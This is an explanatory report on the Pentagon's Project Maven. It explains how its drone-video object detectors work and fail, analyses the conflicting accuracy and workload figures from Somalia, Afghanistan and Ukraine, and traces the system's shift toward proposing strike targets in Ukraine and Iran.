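A neural network calculates boxes, classes and scores from the pixels of an image, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a computer runs the network on a labelled image and calculates the loss *L*, a number that is larger the more the network's output differs from the labels. The computer then adjusts each weight *w* slightly to reduce the loss:

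new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss rises as *w* increases, and *η* is a small step size. The computer repeats this process over the whole collection of images many times. Cukor described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container, according to the Department of Defense. The code can be that short because almost everything the network has learned is in the weights.

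Training takes a lot of computing power, mostly from graphics processors. The Pentagon had spent billions of dollars moving its work to the cloud, but Allen reports that none of that equipment was suited to training, so the Maven team built its own computing clusters.

Engineers test a trained network on labelled images they kept out of its training. Those images should come from different flights than the training images. Otherwise, nearly identical frames can end up in both sets, and the network scores well on scenes that were already in its training data.

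Giving all four startups the same data made their algorithms easier to compare, since differences in test scores could not come from differences in the data. But the algorithms also shared any gaps in the data. If the data included no trucks in snow, none of the algorithms had learned from examples of them, and picking the best of the four would not solve that problem.

### From a frame to a place on the map

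The first Maven algorithms ran on the ground computers that received the drone's video, according to Government Executive. For each possible object in a frame, a detector produces the position and size of a box, an object class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The software hides any box whose score falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an analyst sees a box around a truck that scores 0.52 but not around one that scores 0.48.

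This is why the boxes flicker. Suppose a parked truck scores 0.52, 0.48, 0.53 and 0.49 in four successive frames. Its box appears, disappears, reappears and disappears again in less than a seventh of a second. Small changes in the picture, such as those caused by camera shake or video compression, are enough to shift the score. A detector that processes each frame separately doesn't use the fact that a truck was in the same spot a thirtieth of a second earlier. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's first algorithms worked this way and that operators found the flickering very distracting.

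False marks also add up quickly, even at a low rate. An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames, so one false mark per 1,000 frames means 108 an hour, or almost two a minute.

Tracking helps with both problems. A tracker links boxes in successive frames that probably show the same object. It predicts where each object will be in the next frame and looks for a new box that overlaps the predicted one. Engineers often measure the overlap as intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 20 pixels square and one is 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 200 square pixels and cover 600, so the result is one-third. The tracker also continues a track through a few frames in which the detector finds nothing, so the analyst sees a steady box.

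A tracker can also wait before it shows a box, for example until the detector has marked the object in three of five successive frames. If the detector finds a truck in 90 per cent of frames and its errors in different frames are independent, the truck passes this test more than 99 per cent of the time. False marks that occur at random in one frame in 1,000 pass it less than once in 900 hours.

In real video, however, the errors are not independent. A rock that looks like a building in one frame will probably look like one in the next 30. Tracking removes brief errors but gives persistent ones like this a steady box, which makes them look more convincing.

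Trackers can also confuse one object with another. *Evaluation of ATR algorithms employing motion imagery*, a paper on testing automatic target recognition, notes that even vehicles in plain view can be hard to track when there are many of them or their paths cross often. If the software swaps two cars at a junction, an analyst tracing the first car back to its origin will follow the second car's route.

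The Maven team also had to decide how to mark a detected object. According to Manson, one option was to cover the object with a blob, but a blob over a person could hide something on their shoulder, such as a weapon. A box around the person left them visible.

The last step was to find each object's position on the ground. The team connected its algorithm to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that displays an object's location on a map. Shanahan told Government Executive that analysts had previously done this by hand. Programs of this kind typically start with the aircraft's position and the camera's direction, project a line through the box and calculate where the line meets the ground. If the object is five kilometres from the camera, an error of half a degree in the angle shifts the calculated position by about 44 metres. The aircraft also has to supply its location data, which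 a third of the aircraft in the Pentagon's 2013 test did not do.

### Recall, precision and the threshold

Suppose the software sorts video into short clips and flags those in which it has marked a particular kind of object. There are four possible results. A true positive (*TP*) is a flagged clip that contains the object, and a false positive (*FP*) is a flagged clip that does not. A false negative (*FN*) is an unflagged clip that contains the object, and a true negative (*TN*) is an unflagged clip that does not. Three measures follow from these counts:

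- Recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*), the share of clips with the object that the software flags.
- Precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*), the share of flagged clips that really contain the object.
- False-alarm rate = *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*), the share of clips without the object that the software flags anyway.

The numbers in this example are invented. Drones record 60,000 one-minute clips, or 1,000 hours of video, which is about what the Air Force collected in a day in 2012. A rocket launcher appears in 60 of the clips. The table shows the results of running the same detector at two different thresholds.

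| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Clips flagged | 1,253 | 162 |
| Flagged correctly | 54 | 42 |
| False alarms | 1,199 | 120 |
| Precision | About 4% | About 26% |
| Launchers missed | 6 | 18 |
| Clips not flagged | 58,747 | 59,838 |
| Time to watch the flagged clips | 21 hours | 2.7 hours |

With the lower threshold, about 24 of every 25 flagged clips are false alarms because launchers are so rare. The software flags only 2 per cent of the 59,940 clips without a launcher, but that is about 1,199 clips, far more than the 54 it flags correctly. If half the clips contained a launcher, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 98 per cent. Precision measured on test footage full of launchers is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary footage.

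The stricter threshold saves analysts about 18 hours of watching but misses 12 more launchers. With the looser threshold, analysts spend about 91 extra minutes for each additional launcher they find. That time is well spent if the launcher is about to fire on a base, but probably not if the aim is a rough count of military vehicles in a province. Moving the threshold can reduce either the work or the misses, but it always increases the other, so reducing both requires a better detector.

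Human viewers make the same trade-off when deciding whether to report a target, but each uses their own criterion. A single software threshold can apply to every feed in the fleet, so whoever sets it affects how many launchers the whole organisation misses.

False alarms are also much easier to notice than misses. An analyst who opens a wrongly flagged clip soon sees that it shows no launcher. The six missed launchers go unnoticed unless someone checks the 58,747 unflagged clips. Users will therefore tend to complain about false alarms and ask for a stricter threshold, even when the misses do more harm.

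Accuracy is a poor summary of performance because a program that never flags anything would classify 99.9 per cent of the clips in the example correctly while missing every launcher. Officials still often described Maven's performance with a single accuracy figure.

Recall also depends on what counts as finding an object. *Evaluation of ATR algorithms employing motion imagery* raises the question of whether software must follow a vehicle through a whole clip or only detect it in a single frame. At 30 frames a second, a one-minute clip has 1,800 frames, and a detector that marks a truck in just one of them passes the single-frame test but fails the whole-clip test. Testers can also count false alarms in different ways: per frame, per clip or per area. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it went into use in Ukraine.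 At that rate, a sensor covering 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 of them.

To calculate recall, testers need to know how many objects were in the video, and they usually rely on people to count them. If a labeller overlooks a man in the bushes and the detector marks him, the test records a false alarm. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had no baseline for human performance and found it hard to tell whether its algorithms were better or worse than people.

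### What breaks a detector

A detector works best on images that resemble those it learned from. Shanahan said the place where the team first used its algorithm had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training footage, or had animals the footage didn't show. The team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days.

Larger changes of scenery reduced performance more. Models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy*. People in Afghanistan had stood out against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines they were in front of thick green jungle. During training, a network adjusts to anything that helps separate objects from the rest of the picture, including the background. If most of the trucks in the training images are dark shapes on pale ground, the network may come to depend on that contrast.

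A detector can also find objects where there are none. Early Maven algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, trees as people and rocks as buildings. There was little reason to look for school buses in a campaign against the Islamic State, but they are one of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet contest. The label may have come from a network first trained on ordinary photographs, although this is a guess.

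Weather also interferes with the software. In Ukraine the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow, Manson told The Wire China. If a drone boat had only one camera, a little spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship.

In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program that had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right only about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. A stricter confidence threshold would not have helped much, because the wrong answers had high scores. A confidence score is reliable only if someone has compared it with actual results under similar conditions.

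Altitude affects how many pixels an object covers. At five centimetres of ground per pixel, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 3,240 pixels. At 50 centimetres per pixel, it covers about 32. Small objects are also harder to locate correctly. Many tests accept a box only if its intersection over union with the labeller's box is at least 0.5. An error of two pixels to one side hardly matters for a box 40 pixels wide, but for a box four pixels wide it reduces the intersection over union to one-third, and the test counts both a miss and a false alarm.

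Objects can change as well. In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms could not tell intact Russian tanks from those with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. An enemy can cause similar failures deliberately by putting a net over a truck or parking it under a tree. Allen also mentions the risks of an enemy changing an image in a way that people cannot see but that reliably fools the software, or tampering with the data a network learns from. An enemy usually can't edit a drone's video, so the first kind of attack would have to rely on something the camera can film, such as paint, which is harder to get right.

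The usual remedy is to collect new images and retrain the software. In Ukraine, detection scores had fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans used satellites to photograph Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the vendors retrained their algorithms on the pictures. The scores began to recover, but Manson stresses that this took time. An army may not get pictures of enemy equipment in local conditions until the fighting has begun, when delay is most dangerous. To try to avoid this problem with China, the Pentagon started a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships. According to Manson, accuracy was still below what anyone wanted in 2026.

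The algorithms also need continual retraining. Shanahan told OTH in 2017 that an algorithm would probably be obsolete, or at least less useful, after six months.

### What has joined the detectors

Detectors that learn from labelled images were still in use in 2026, and the labelling had become a large business. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's work on imagery in 2023, announced a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years, according to NGA (2024). The startup Enabled Intelligence won the contract, which NGA officials called the US government's largest AI labelling project so far, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*.

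In June 2026 the same company began offering more than half a million hours of labelled drone video from the war in Ukraine, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). That is about one and a half times what the Air Force's drones transmitted in 2011. At 30 frames a second, half a million hours is 54 billion frames, so people can have labelled only a small sample by hand. The footage shows real weather and terrain, which should help with some of the failures described above. But the company did not say where it got the video, which buyers worried about tampering would want to know.

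NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven's successes include improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no figures, so readers cannot tell which objects and conditions this applies to.

Microsoft's *FMV Grounding* describes the company's own detector, which finds six classes of object in drone video and other overhead imagery: people, vehicles, bikes, aircraft, ships and other maritime objects. The model learned from about three million labels. On Microsoft's internal test, its average recall was 83.43 per cent, which means it missed about one object in six. Its mean average precision was 71.55 per cent. Testers calculate this by lowering the confidence threshold step by step, averaging the precision across the resulting levels of recall, and then averaging the results for all the classes. The figure therefore does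 not mean that 71.55 per cent of the boxes an analyst sees are correct.

The same model scored almost 98 per cent for ships on one public test and almost 99 per cent on another that uses drone footage. Ships on open water are probably much easier to find than people in a crowded street, so the higher scores are a poor guide to how well the model would work over a town.

It is also slow for live video. Microsoft gives an average of about 200 milliseconds per image on one Nvidia V100, a graphics processor from 2017. That is five frames a second, so keeping up with a camera that records 30 frames a second would take six of these processors, a faster chip, or skipping five of every six frames.

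Vision-language models, a newer development, learn from images together with text. Users can ask for an object in words, even if it isn't on a list of classes. The mapping company Esri has added one such detector, Grounding DINO, to its software, so a user can type "ships" or "solar panels" and get boxes around them. Another model in the same software writes a description of an image when asked "What do you see in this image?"

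This flexibility can reduce the need for labelled images but does not guarantee better detection. *Geospatial Analysis and Object Detection for Military Vehicles*, a thesis from George Washington University, found that language-guided detection seemed to need less retraining. After training on labelled examples, the language-guided method came within 20 per cent of conventional detectors on one collection of aircraft images but trailed them on two others. Microsoft built its video model on Grounding DINO and limited it to six classes, so users can only narrow the search within that list. The company argues that this keeps the output "focused and auditable".

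Some systems combine an object detector with vision-language models. *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes one in which small vision-language models check what a lightweight detector finds. The models are small enough to run on a military robot, and the system does not need training on examples of the particular targets.

A second check could be useful in the invented rocket launcher example. Suppose the detector uses the lower threshold and flags 1,253 clips. A second model then keeps 95 per cent of the correct ones and rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms. Analysts would receive about 171 clips, 51 of which contain a launcher. That is nearly the same workload as with the stricter threshold, but with nine more launchers found. The second model cannot recover the six launchers that the detector missed, because it never receives those clips.

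Vision-language models can also describe what happens in a video over time. VANTAGE-Bench, a test described by Clemson University, tests whether models can give the start and end times of an event, or divide a video into events and describe each one. In another task, the model is given a box around an object in the first frame and must locate that object in all the others. It has to answer in a single pass, without the frame-by-frame updates that an ordinary tracker uses.

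NGA plans to use generative AI to search imagery and discover new types of objects. The Maven Smart System already has generative AI functions alongside its computer-vision detections, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an article by the Washington think tank CSIS. Software could write descriptions of the archived video, as television loggers do for their footage, without anyone having to watch it all first. An analyst could then search for a man digging beside a road even if nobody had made digging an object class. As with tags that people write, the search would miss anything the descriptions left out.

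## What happened when analysts used it

Special operations forces at Baledogle, a military airfield north-west of Mogadishu, Somalia, were the first to use Maven's software in the field. The Maven team had made less progress with the armed services than it wanted, so it turned to its own contacts, and one member knew a commander in Somalia. Katrina Manson told Hendrix that the team also chose the country partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers", although American strikes in Somalia did kill civilians.

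In one of his most controversial decisions, Cukor sent the software into live operations after minimal testing. According to Manson, Cukor argued that this was the only way to improve the software and to teach troops when to trust it.

### Somalia, December 2017

The algorithms worked badly at first. The software was difficult to install because the base's older computer systems required many security safeguards. Once it was running, its marks flickered on and off, and it marked everything it could recognise. An analyst following one man through a village doesn't need a box around every parked car, so even correct marks were a nuisance.

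The analysts soon stopped using the software. Kraus writes that the operators found it useless and disconnected it, and quotes Manson's remark that it "may as well have been in a closet".

The Maven team then sent someone who understood drone video analysis. This specialist worked among the analysts, in effect as free labour, and encouraged them to try the algorithms again and adjust how they used them. One choice was whether to mark a detected person with an outline or a blob. A blob could hide a weapon, so the software could detect a person correctly and still make the analyst's judgment worse.

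Early users asked for alerts about activity near the area an analyst was watching, a way to track a chosen object, and help in learning a place's pattern of life. They also wanted to click on a dot to create a record of a possible target. The political scientist Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, describe these requests in a 2020 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. A detector running on one narrow-view feed could not have provided alerts about everything nearby, because the camera records nothing outside its frame.

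The software's first clear success came during a live American raid, when an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had noticed. Such a detection could save lives, because a hidden person can shoot at approaching soldiers. Manson told Hendrix that before that raid, even the person responsible for persuading troops to use Maven had thought it would never work.

It is still only one case, and people remember it because it went well. A detector that marks one empty bush in 20 as a person, for example, would have about a 5 per cent chance of marking the occupied bush by luck, without detecting the person in it. Ruling out luck would require knowing how many other bushes the detector marked that night.

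In May 2018 Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, said the algorithm had "a couple of times already" picked up things the human eye had missed, according to C4ISRNET.

### Why the first reports disagreed

On 21 December 2017, within weeks of the first deployment, Allen reported that Maven's technologies were "getting strong praise from their military intelligence users". He called the project's success "frankly incredible".

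The praise may have come from different people. Allen describes experienced users of drone video who tried early versions during development and told the engineers when they were going wrong. People who helped shape a tool are likely to be more patient with its faults than people who receive it in the middle of an operation. Allen was also judging how quickly the Pentagon had built and delivered the software, and by that standard Maven had succeeded even if the operators at Baledogle unplugged it.

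The same person could also hold both opinions. Shultz and Clarke write that the first teams, from a naval special warfare group, were not immediately impressed but could see the software's potential. Allen could have heard enthusiasm about the potential, while Manson's sources remembered the disappointment.

Manson's account is better evidence than Allen's of how the software performed in daily use, because Allen names no users and gives no accuracy figures. Manson's sources were recalling events years later and may have exaggerated the early failures, since a disastrous start makes the project's later success more impressive. But Shultz and Clarke also report many false detections and an accuracy of only about 50 per cent. Clarke's command was Maven's main early partner, so he had little reason to make the results look worse than they were.

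Government Executive published more favourable numbers at the time. It reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time a few days into the first trial, and about 80 per cent after just over a week and several updates. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* later repeated the 80 per cent figure but omitted the earlier one.

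This trial was probably the one in Somalia, though Government Executive placed it in the Middle East. Shanahan had told OTH a few weeks earlier that the first units were in Africa, and Floyd later said the first algorithm went to Africa Command, where staff retrained it six times in five days. Government Executive also reported six revisions, but over about eight days.

According to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong even after the operators had begun to find it useful. Both this and the 80 per cent figure can be true if they measure different things. Suppose a video shows 100 people, cars and buildings. The software marks 80 of them correctly but also puts 90 marks on trees, rocks and shadows. It has found 80 per cent of the objects, but 90 of its 170 marks, or 53 per cent, are wrong.

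Shanahan had forecast the "worst of both worlds", in which the software would work perfectly well but analysts would keep staring at the screen. What happened didn't quite match this. At Baledogle the software worked badly, and the analysts who disconnected it went back to watching as before. The forecast fits the later stage better, when analysts used the software but still had to watch the video themselves.

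### Afghanistan and the spread of 2018

By May 2018 the software had reached six locations in Africa and the Middle East. During that year it spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, according to Kraus. This shows how widely the military made it available, but not how much analysts used it. Many potential users were still reluctant, and those who did use it usually added its marks to their existing video program. By then Maven was also analysing text, photographs, and footage from security cameras and blimps, so some of the growth may have been unrelated to drones.

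Floyd described two controls that gave analysts some influence over the software. One was a button labelled "train AI". If the software marked a palm tree as a person, for example, an analyst could press the button to save the frames before and after the mistake. Other people then relabelled the frames, and the developers retrained the algorithm, sometimes within a day. Some of the best labellers were recruits waiting for their security clearances, who did the work for three or four months.

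The other was a slider for the confidence threshold. Floyd said some operators might want to see only marks with a confidence of 80 per cent or more, while others might lower the threshold to 20 per cent to find things a person would normally miss. The lower setting would produce more discoveries like the man in the bushes, but also more mistakes like the palm trees. Two analysts with different settings could see different marks on the same video, so an accuracy figure means little unless the setting is also given.

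In Afghanistan, the software often mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. *Point, click, destroy*, The Economist's review of Manson's book, describes the best-known success from Maven's early years. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later tested Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

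Forty seconds is a long time just before a strike. In Kabul in 2021, a child was visible two minutes before the launch, but the strike team did not notice. Software that reliably marked people as they came into view could give a crew time to stop.

But the test favored the software, because the team chose a video in which a human analyst had been slow. Speed is also a poor measure of a detector. The software processes frames almost as they arrive, so it will often mark a clearly visible person almost at once or not at all, and the misses have no detection time to compare. A fairer test would use many videos, chosen before anyone knew how the analysts had done, and would count misses and false alarms by both the analysts and the software.

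### Accuracy in the field

The figures reported for Maven up to 2022 vary widely.

| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, after a few days | About 60% of objects identified correctly | Government Executive |
| First trial, after just over a week | About 80% identified correctly | Government Executive |
| Early special operations use | Detections about 50% accurate | Shultz and Clarke |
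| Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, best models | About 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10–30% | The Wire China |

These numbers can't be read as a trend because the places, objects and cameras changed. The sources also don't define "accuracy", "success" or "detection score", which may mean different things. Still, good results in one place were a poor guide to results in another. According to The Economist's review, the team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

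People also make mistakes, so it is useful to compare the system with analysts doing the same job. Manson told Bateman about five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. But the Maven team had no baseline for human performance when it began.

Bloomberg published a rare direct comparison of soldiers and Maven in February 2024. Soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The corps had been testing Maven on satellite images since 2020, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), so the result may not apply to drone video.

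Whether software with these scores helps depends on how people use it. Suppose there are 100 tanks, and soldiers who search every image find 84 of them, while the software finds 60. If the soldiers also check the software's marks, and the software is as likely to find the tanks they missed as the others, the total rises to about 94. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a tank under a net is hard for both to find. If the soldiers look only at what the software has marked, they can find at most 60 tanks, and only about 50 if they recognise 84 per cent of those.

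But the soldiers may not have time to search every image. If they can search only a share *c* of them, they find 84*c* tanks without the software and about 50 (84 × 0.6) with it. The software therefore helps if they have time for less than 60 per cent of the images, assuming false alarms take no time to check. In snow, where it finds fewer than 30 per cent of the tanks, it helps only if they have time for less than 30 per cent.

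The Maven team made a similar argument without the arithmetic. Manson told The Wire China that its members thought it was unfair to compare algorithms with people, because algorithms could search far more territory than any person and pass on what they found for people to check. Modern War Institute (2026) likewise concludes that algorithms can outdo people at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

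Confidence scores are no substitute for such comparisons. The experimental program that the Air Force tested in 2021, which was not part of Maven, gave its results a confidence of 90 per cent but was right only about 25 per cent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, said the program did badly because it had been given the wrong training data, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, originally a Defense One story.

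Both results are old, and computer vision has improved greatly since, so they probably understate what current software can do in familiar conditions. But there is no published field figure from 2025 or 2026 for how many objects Maven finds in drone video or how many of its marks are correct. The NGA gives no numbers to support its claim that Maven's models match or exceed people, and Microsoft's 83 per cent recall comes from an internal test of a different product.

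Recent evidence from the field is mixed. The military showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy on ships was still lower than anyone would want. A Ukrainian who uses semi-autonomous weapons told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged, though this was one operator's estimate and he was not describing Maven.

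Better figures may exist but not be public. Kraus notes that the Pentagon has exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests for years and that the project's budget is classified. The secrecy began soon after the Google protest, so outsiders have more detailed numbers for Maven's first two weeks than for the past two years.

### Whether analysts got time back

No published study shows that Maven reduced the amount of unwatched footage or gave analysts more time to think. Shanahan said in December 2017 that the software "starts the process of giving analysts a little bit of time back", and that he hoped "a little bit" would become a lot. In a 2018 article, Weinbaum and Shanahan described giving analysts time for the hardest problems as a goal. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) still said that analysts would "in theory" spend more of their time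 confirming what the software had found.

In 2020, Shultz and Clarke made the stronger claim that Maven had already shown it could lower the cost of moving information from sensor to analyst to commander. They also mentioned then-recent assessments by special operations leaders of a "near-transformative" effect, but gave no figures for hours saved or video watched.

Checking the software's marks takes time too. Suppose it shows 120 new marks an hour and an analyst spends ten seconds on each. That is 20 minutes of checking, ten of them wasted if half the marks are wrong. The analyst still saves 40 minutes if they can ignore the rest of the video, but has 20 minutes of extra work if they must also watch the whole live feed. Labelling and retraining add work for other people.

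The closest thing to a measurement comes from an October 2021 Army exercise that used satellite images. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the 18th Airborne Corps reported that AI had improved accuracy and cut the time from identifying a target to deciding how to deal with it from as much as five hours to one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. The exercise measured how soon a decision was ready, not the total work involved, which could stay the same if more people worked for less time.

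In a 2025 Air Force planning experiment, human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The eight seconds did not include the time people would need to identify the unworkable plans.

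The limited evidence on analysts' time is discouraging. Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues at RAND found in 2021, four years after Maven began, that routine tasks still often kept Air Force analysts from strategic work. More recently, the military seems to have used much of the gain in speed to take on more work. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that language models raised the number of targets the Maven Smart System could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the work now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

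Maven may have helped more with video that nobody was watching. In 2016 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, watched video from small tactical drones in Baghdad and asked who was analysing it. According to Shultz and Clarke, no one was. They say US Central Command collected about 700,000 hours of video in 2017, more than twice what the Air Force's drones transmitted in 2011.

Even a detector that is wrong half the time can be useful for video that no one would otherwise watch. If an analyst checks 20 of its marks and ten are correct, the analyst has found ten objects that would have been missed. People still have not watched the rest of the video, even if software has scanned every frame, and the military has not published how much of it they have since looked at.

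## From sorting footage to proposing targets

Software that draws a box around an object in drone video helps the analyst watching it. To help someone aim a weapon, the software must also locate the object and show its position to the people who control the weapons before the object moves. Project Maven added these abilities from 2018 on.

### A map for the people who fire

Drew Cukor's idea of white dots on a map became the Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir. The platform shows Maven's marks on a map alongside other intelligence. According to CSIS, computer-vision models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and each appears in a yellow box. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources.

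Cukor told an interviewer in March 2026 that people once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The figures are rough, but he was describing a different problem from unwatched footage. Even a perfect detector would not have solved it, because someone would still have had to look up everything else the military knew about the place in the footage.

Cukor also wanted to change who saw the detections. Katrina Manson told Hendrix that Cukor put much of his effort into bypassing the intelligence side of the military and delivering AI straight to operations. With the Maven Smart System, the person planning a strike can look at the detection themselves instead of relying on an analyst who reports to them.

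In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether the platform could help directly with targeting. Maven also began training its models on satellite photographs, because satellites are harder than drones to shoot down or jam, according to Kraus. The corps tried the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that in 2023 and 2024 about 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the cell that handled urgent targets during the Iraq war.

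This would be a hundredfold saving in labour, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war. In an exercise, a wrong identification kills nobody, and the enemy is not trying to survive. The figure of 20 also presumably excludes the people who label images, retrain the algorithms and maintain the platform.

### Points of interest for Ukraine

Soldiers from the corps were already in Wiesbaden, Germany, when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They used the Maven Smart System to look for Russian tanks and positions. The algorithms failed in the snow at first, but by May the corps was frequently passing what it called "points of interest" to the Ukrainians.

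The points often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location for something Ukraine might want to strike, according to Kraus. The Americans avoided the word "target" because they did not want Russia to see them as direct participants in the war. Manson told The Verge that they reserved the word for something that had been through a formal process, and gave the Ukrainians everything short of that. The points became more useful after the United States supplied HIMARS, a rocket launcher that can fire GPS-guided missiles.

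On some days the corps passed along 70 points, and on its busiest day in 2022 it passed 267. These numbers count messages and do not show how many points were correct or how many the Ukrainians acted on. Manson told Bateman that sometimes only seconds passed between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians sending a weapon towards it.

The arrangement divided the decision between two armies. The Americans examined the imagery and prepared information for the Ukrainians, but were not supposed to choose the target. The Ukrainians used that information to choose it.

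By early 2024 American forces were using Maven in their own operations to help find rocket launchers in Yemen, vessels in the Red Sea and possible targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. They used it on a much larger scale in 2026, in the war against Iran.

### From a yellow box to a strike order

The Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, show how a detection can lead to a strike:

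1. A model marks an object in the imagery, and the platform displays the mark.
2. A person reviews the mark and can confirm or reject the label.
3. A user selects the object as a target.
4. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user chooses one and orders the strike.
6. The user watches the result through the available video and other feeds.

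Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow, but each transfer gave someone a chance to notice a mistake.

The demonstrations show what a user can do on the screen, but not the legal procedure around it. Manson told The Verge that the decision to strike remains a separate legal step. Getting permission used to involve many phone calls, and it is now faster partly because the process has moved onto the platform.

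The 18th Airborne Corps divided its own process into six steps and once had people working at every step. Manson says that with Maven, people remain fully responsible for two steps, supervise the software at one and have handed the other three over to it. She does not list the steps in quite this form, so the table relies partly on inference, especially about which step people supervise.

| Step | Who does it with Maven |
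|---|---|
| Assess the approach to the operation | Software |
| Assess the data collected | Software, with a person supervising |
| Decide to act | A person |
| Communicate the decision | Software |
| Carry out the strike | A person |
| Communicate what happened | Software |

A person therefore still approves each strike, but software has done most of the work before that approval. The Pentagon's policy is looser than officials' frequent promise that there will always be a "human in the loop", as Manson pointed out to Hendrix. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean supervising a machine instead of making each decision.

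Large language models help mainly with the later steps. Manson told Bateman that they speed up the work after objects have been found in the imagery, but do not find the objects themselves. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the imagery agency NGA, told Manson that the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help staff develop possible courses of action. According to CSIS, they also help with the paperwork for sharing intelligence with allies.

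The Maven Smart System has used Anthropic's Claude as its model. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That label requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from the products they supply.

### What "5,000 targets a day" measures

According to The Verge, an official told Manson that computer vision had increased the number of targets American forces hit each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to as many as 5,000. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing a WIRED excerpt from her book, attributes the figures to NGA officials.

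GZERO Media instead reports the same figures as the number of targets the system "could process". CSIS describes a tenfold increase in targeting speed from computer vision and a further fivefold increase from language models. Since 100 × 10 × 5 is 5,000, the highest figure may come from multiplying by these two estimates rather than from counting a day's targets.

The war in Iran provides a check because American officials announced how many targets the military struck. In September 2026, Stanley said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of the daily pace after three weeks.

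| Period | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, busiest day of 2022 | 267 | Points passed to Ukraine | Kraus |
| Iran, first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Targets struck | The Verge |
| Iran, first ten days | About 6,000, or 600 a day | Targets struck | Bateman and Manson |
| Iran, after three weeks | 300–500 a day | Pace of the strike campaign | Al-Monitor |
| Iran, 38 days | 13,000, or 342 a day | Targets struck | Harper |

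At 5,000 a day, American forces would have struck 190,000 targets in those 38 days. They struck about 7 per cent of that number, so the 5,000 figure is a claim about capacity. The lower strike count doesn't disprove it, since aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets can all run short before the software reaches its limit.

American forces struck 1,000 targets on at least one day, but this does not prove that Maven found them. Planners can choose many of the targets for the first day of a war in advance. Manson distinguishes these from "dynamic" targets, which are moving or had not been chosen beforehand, and the published totals combine the two.

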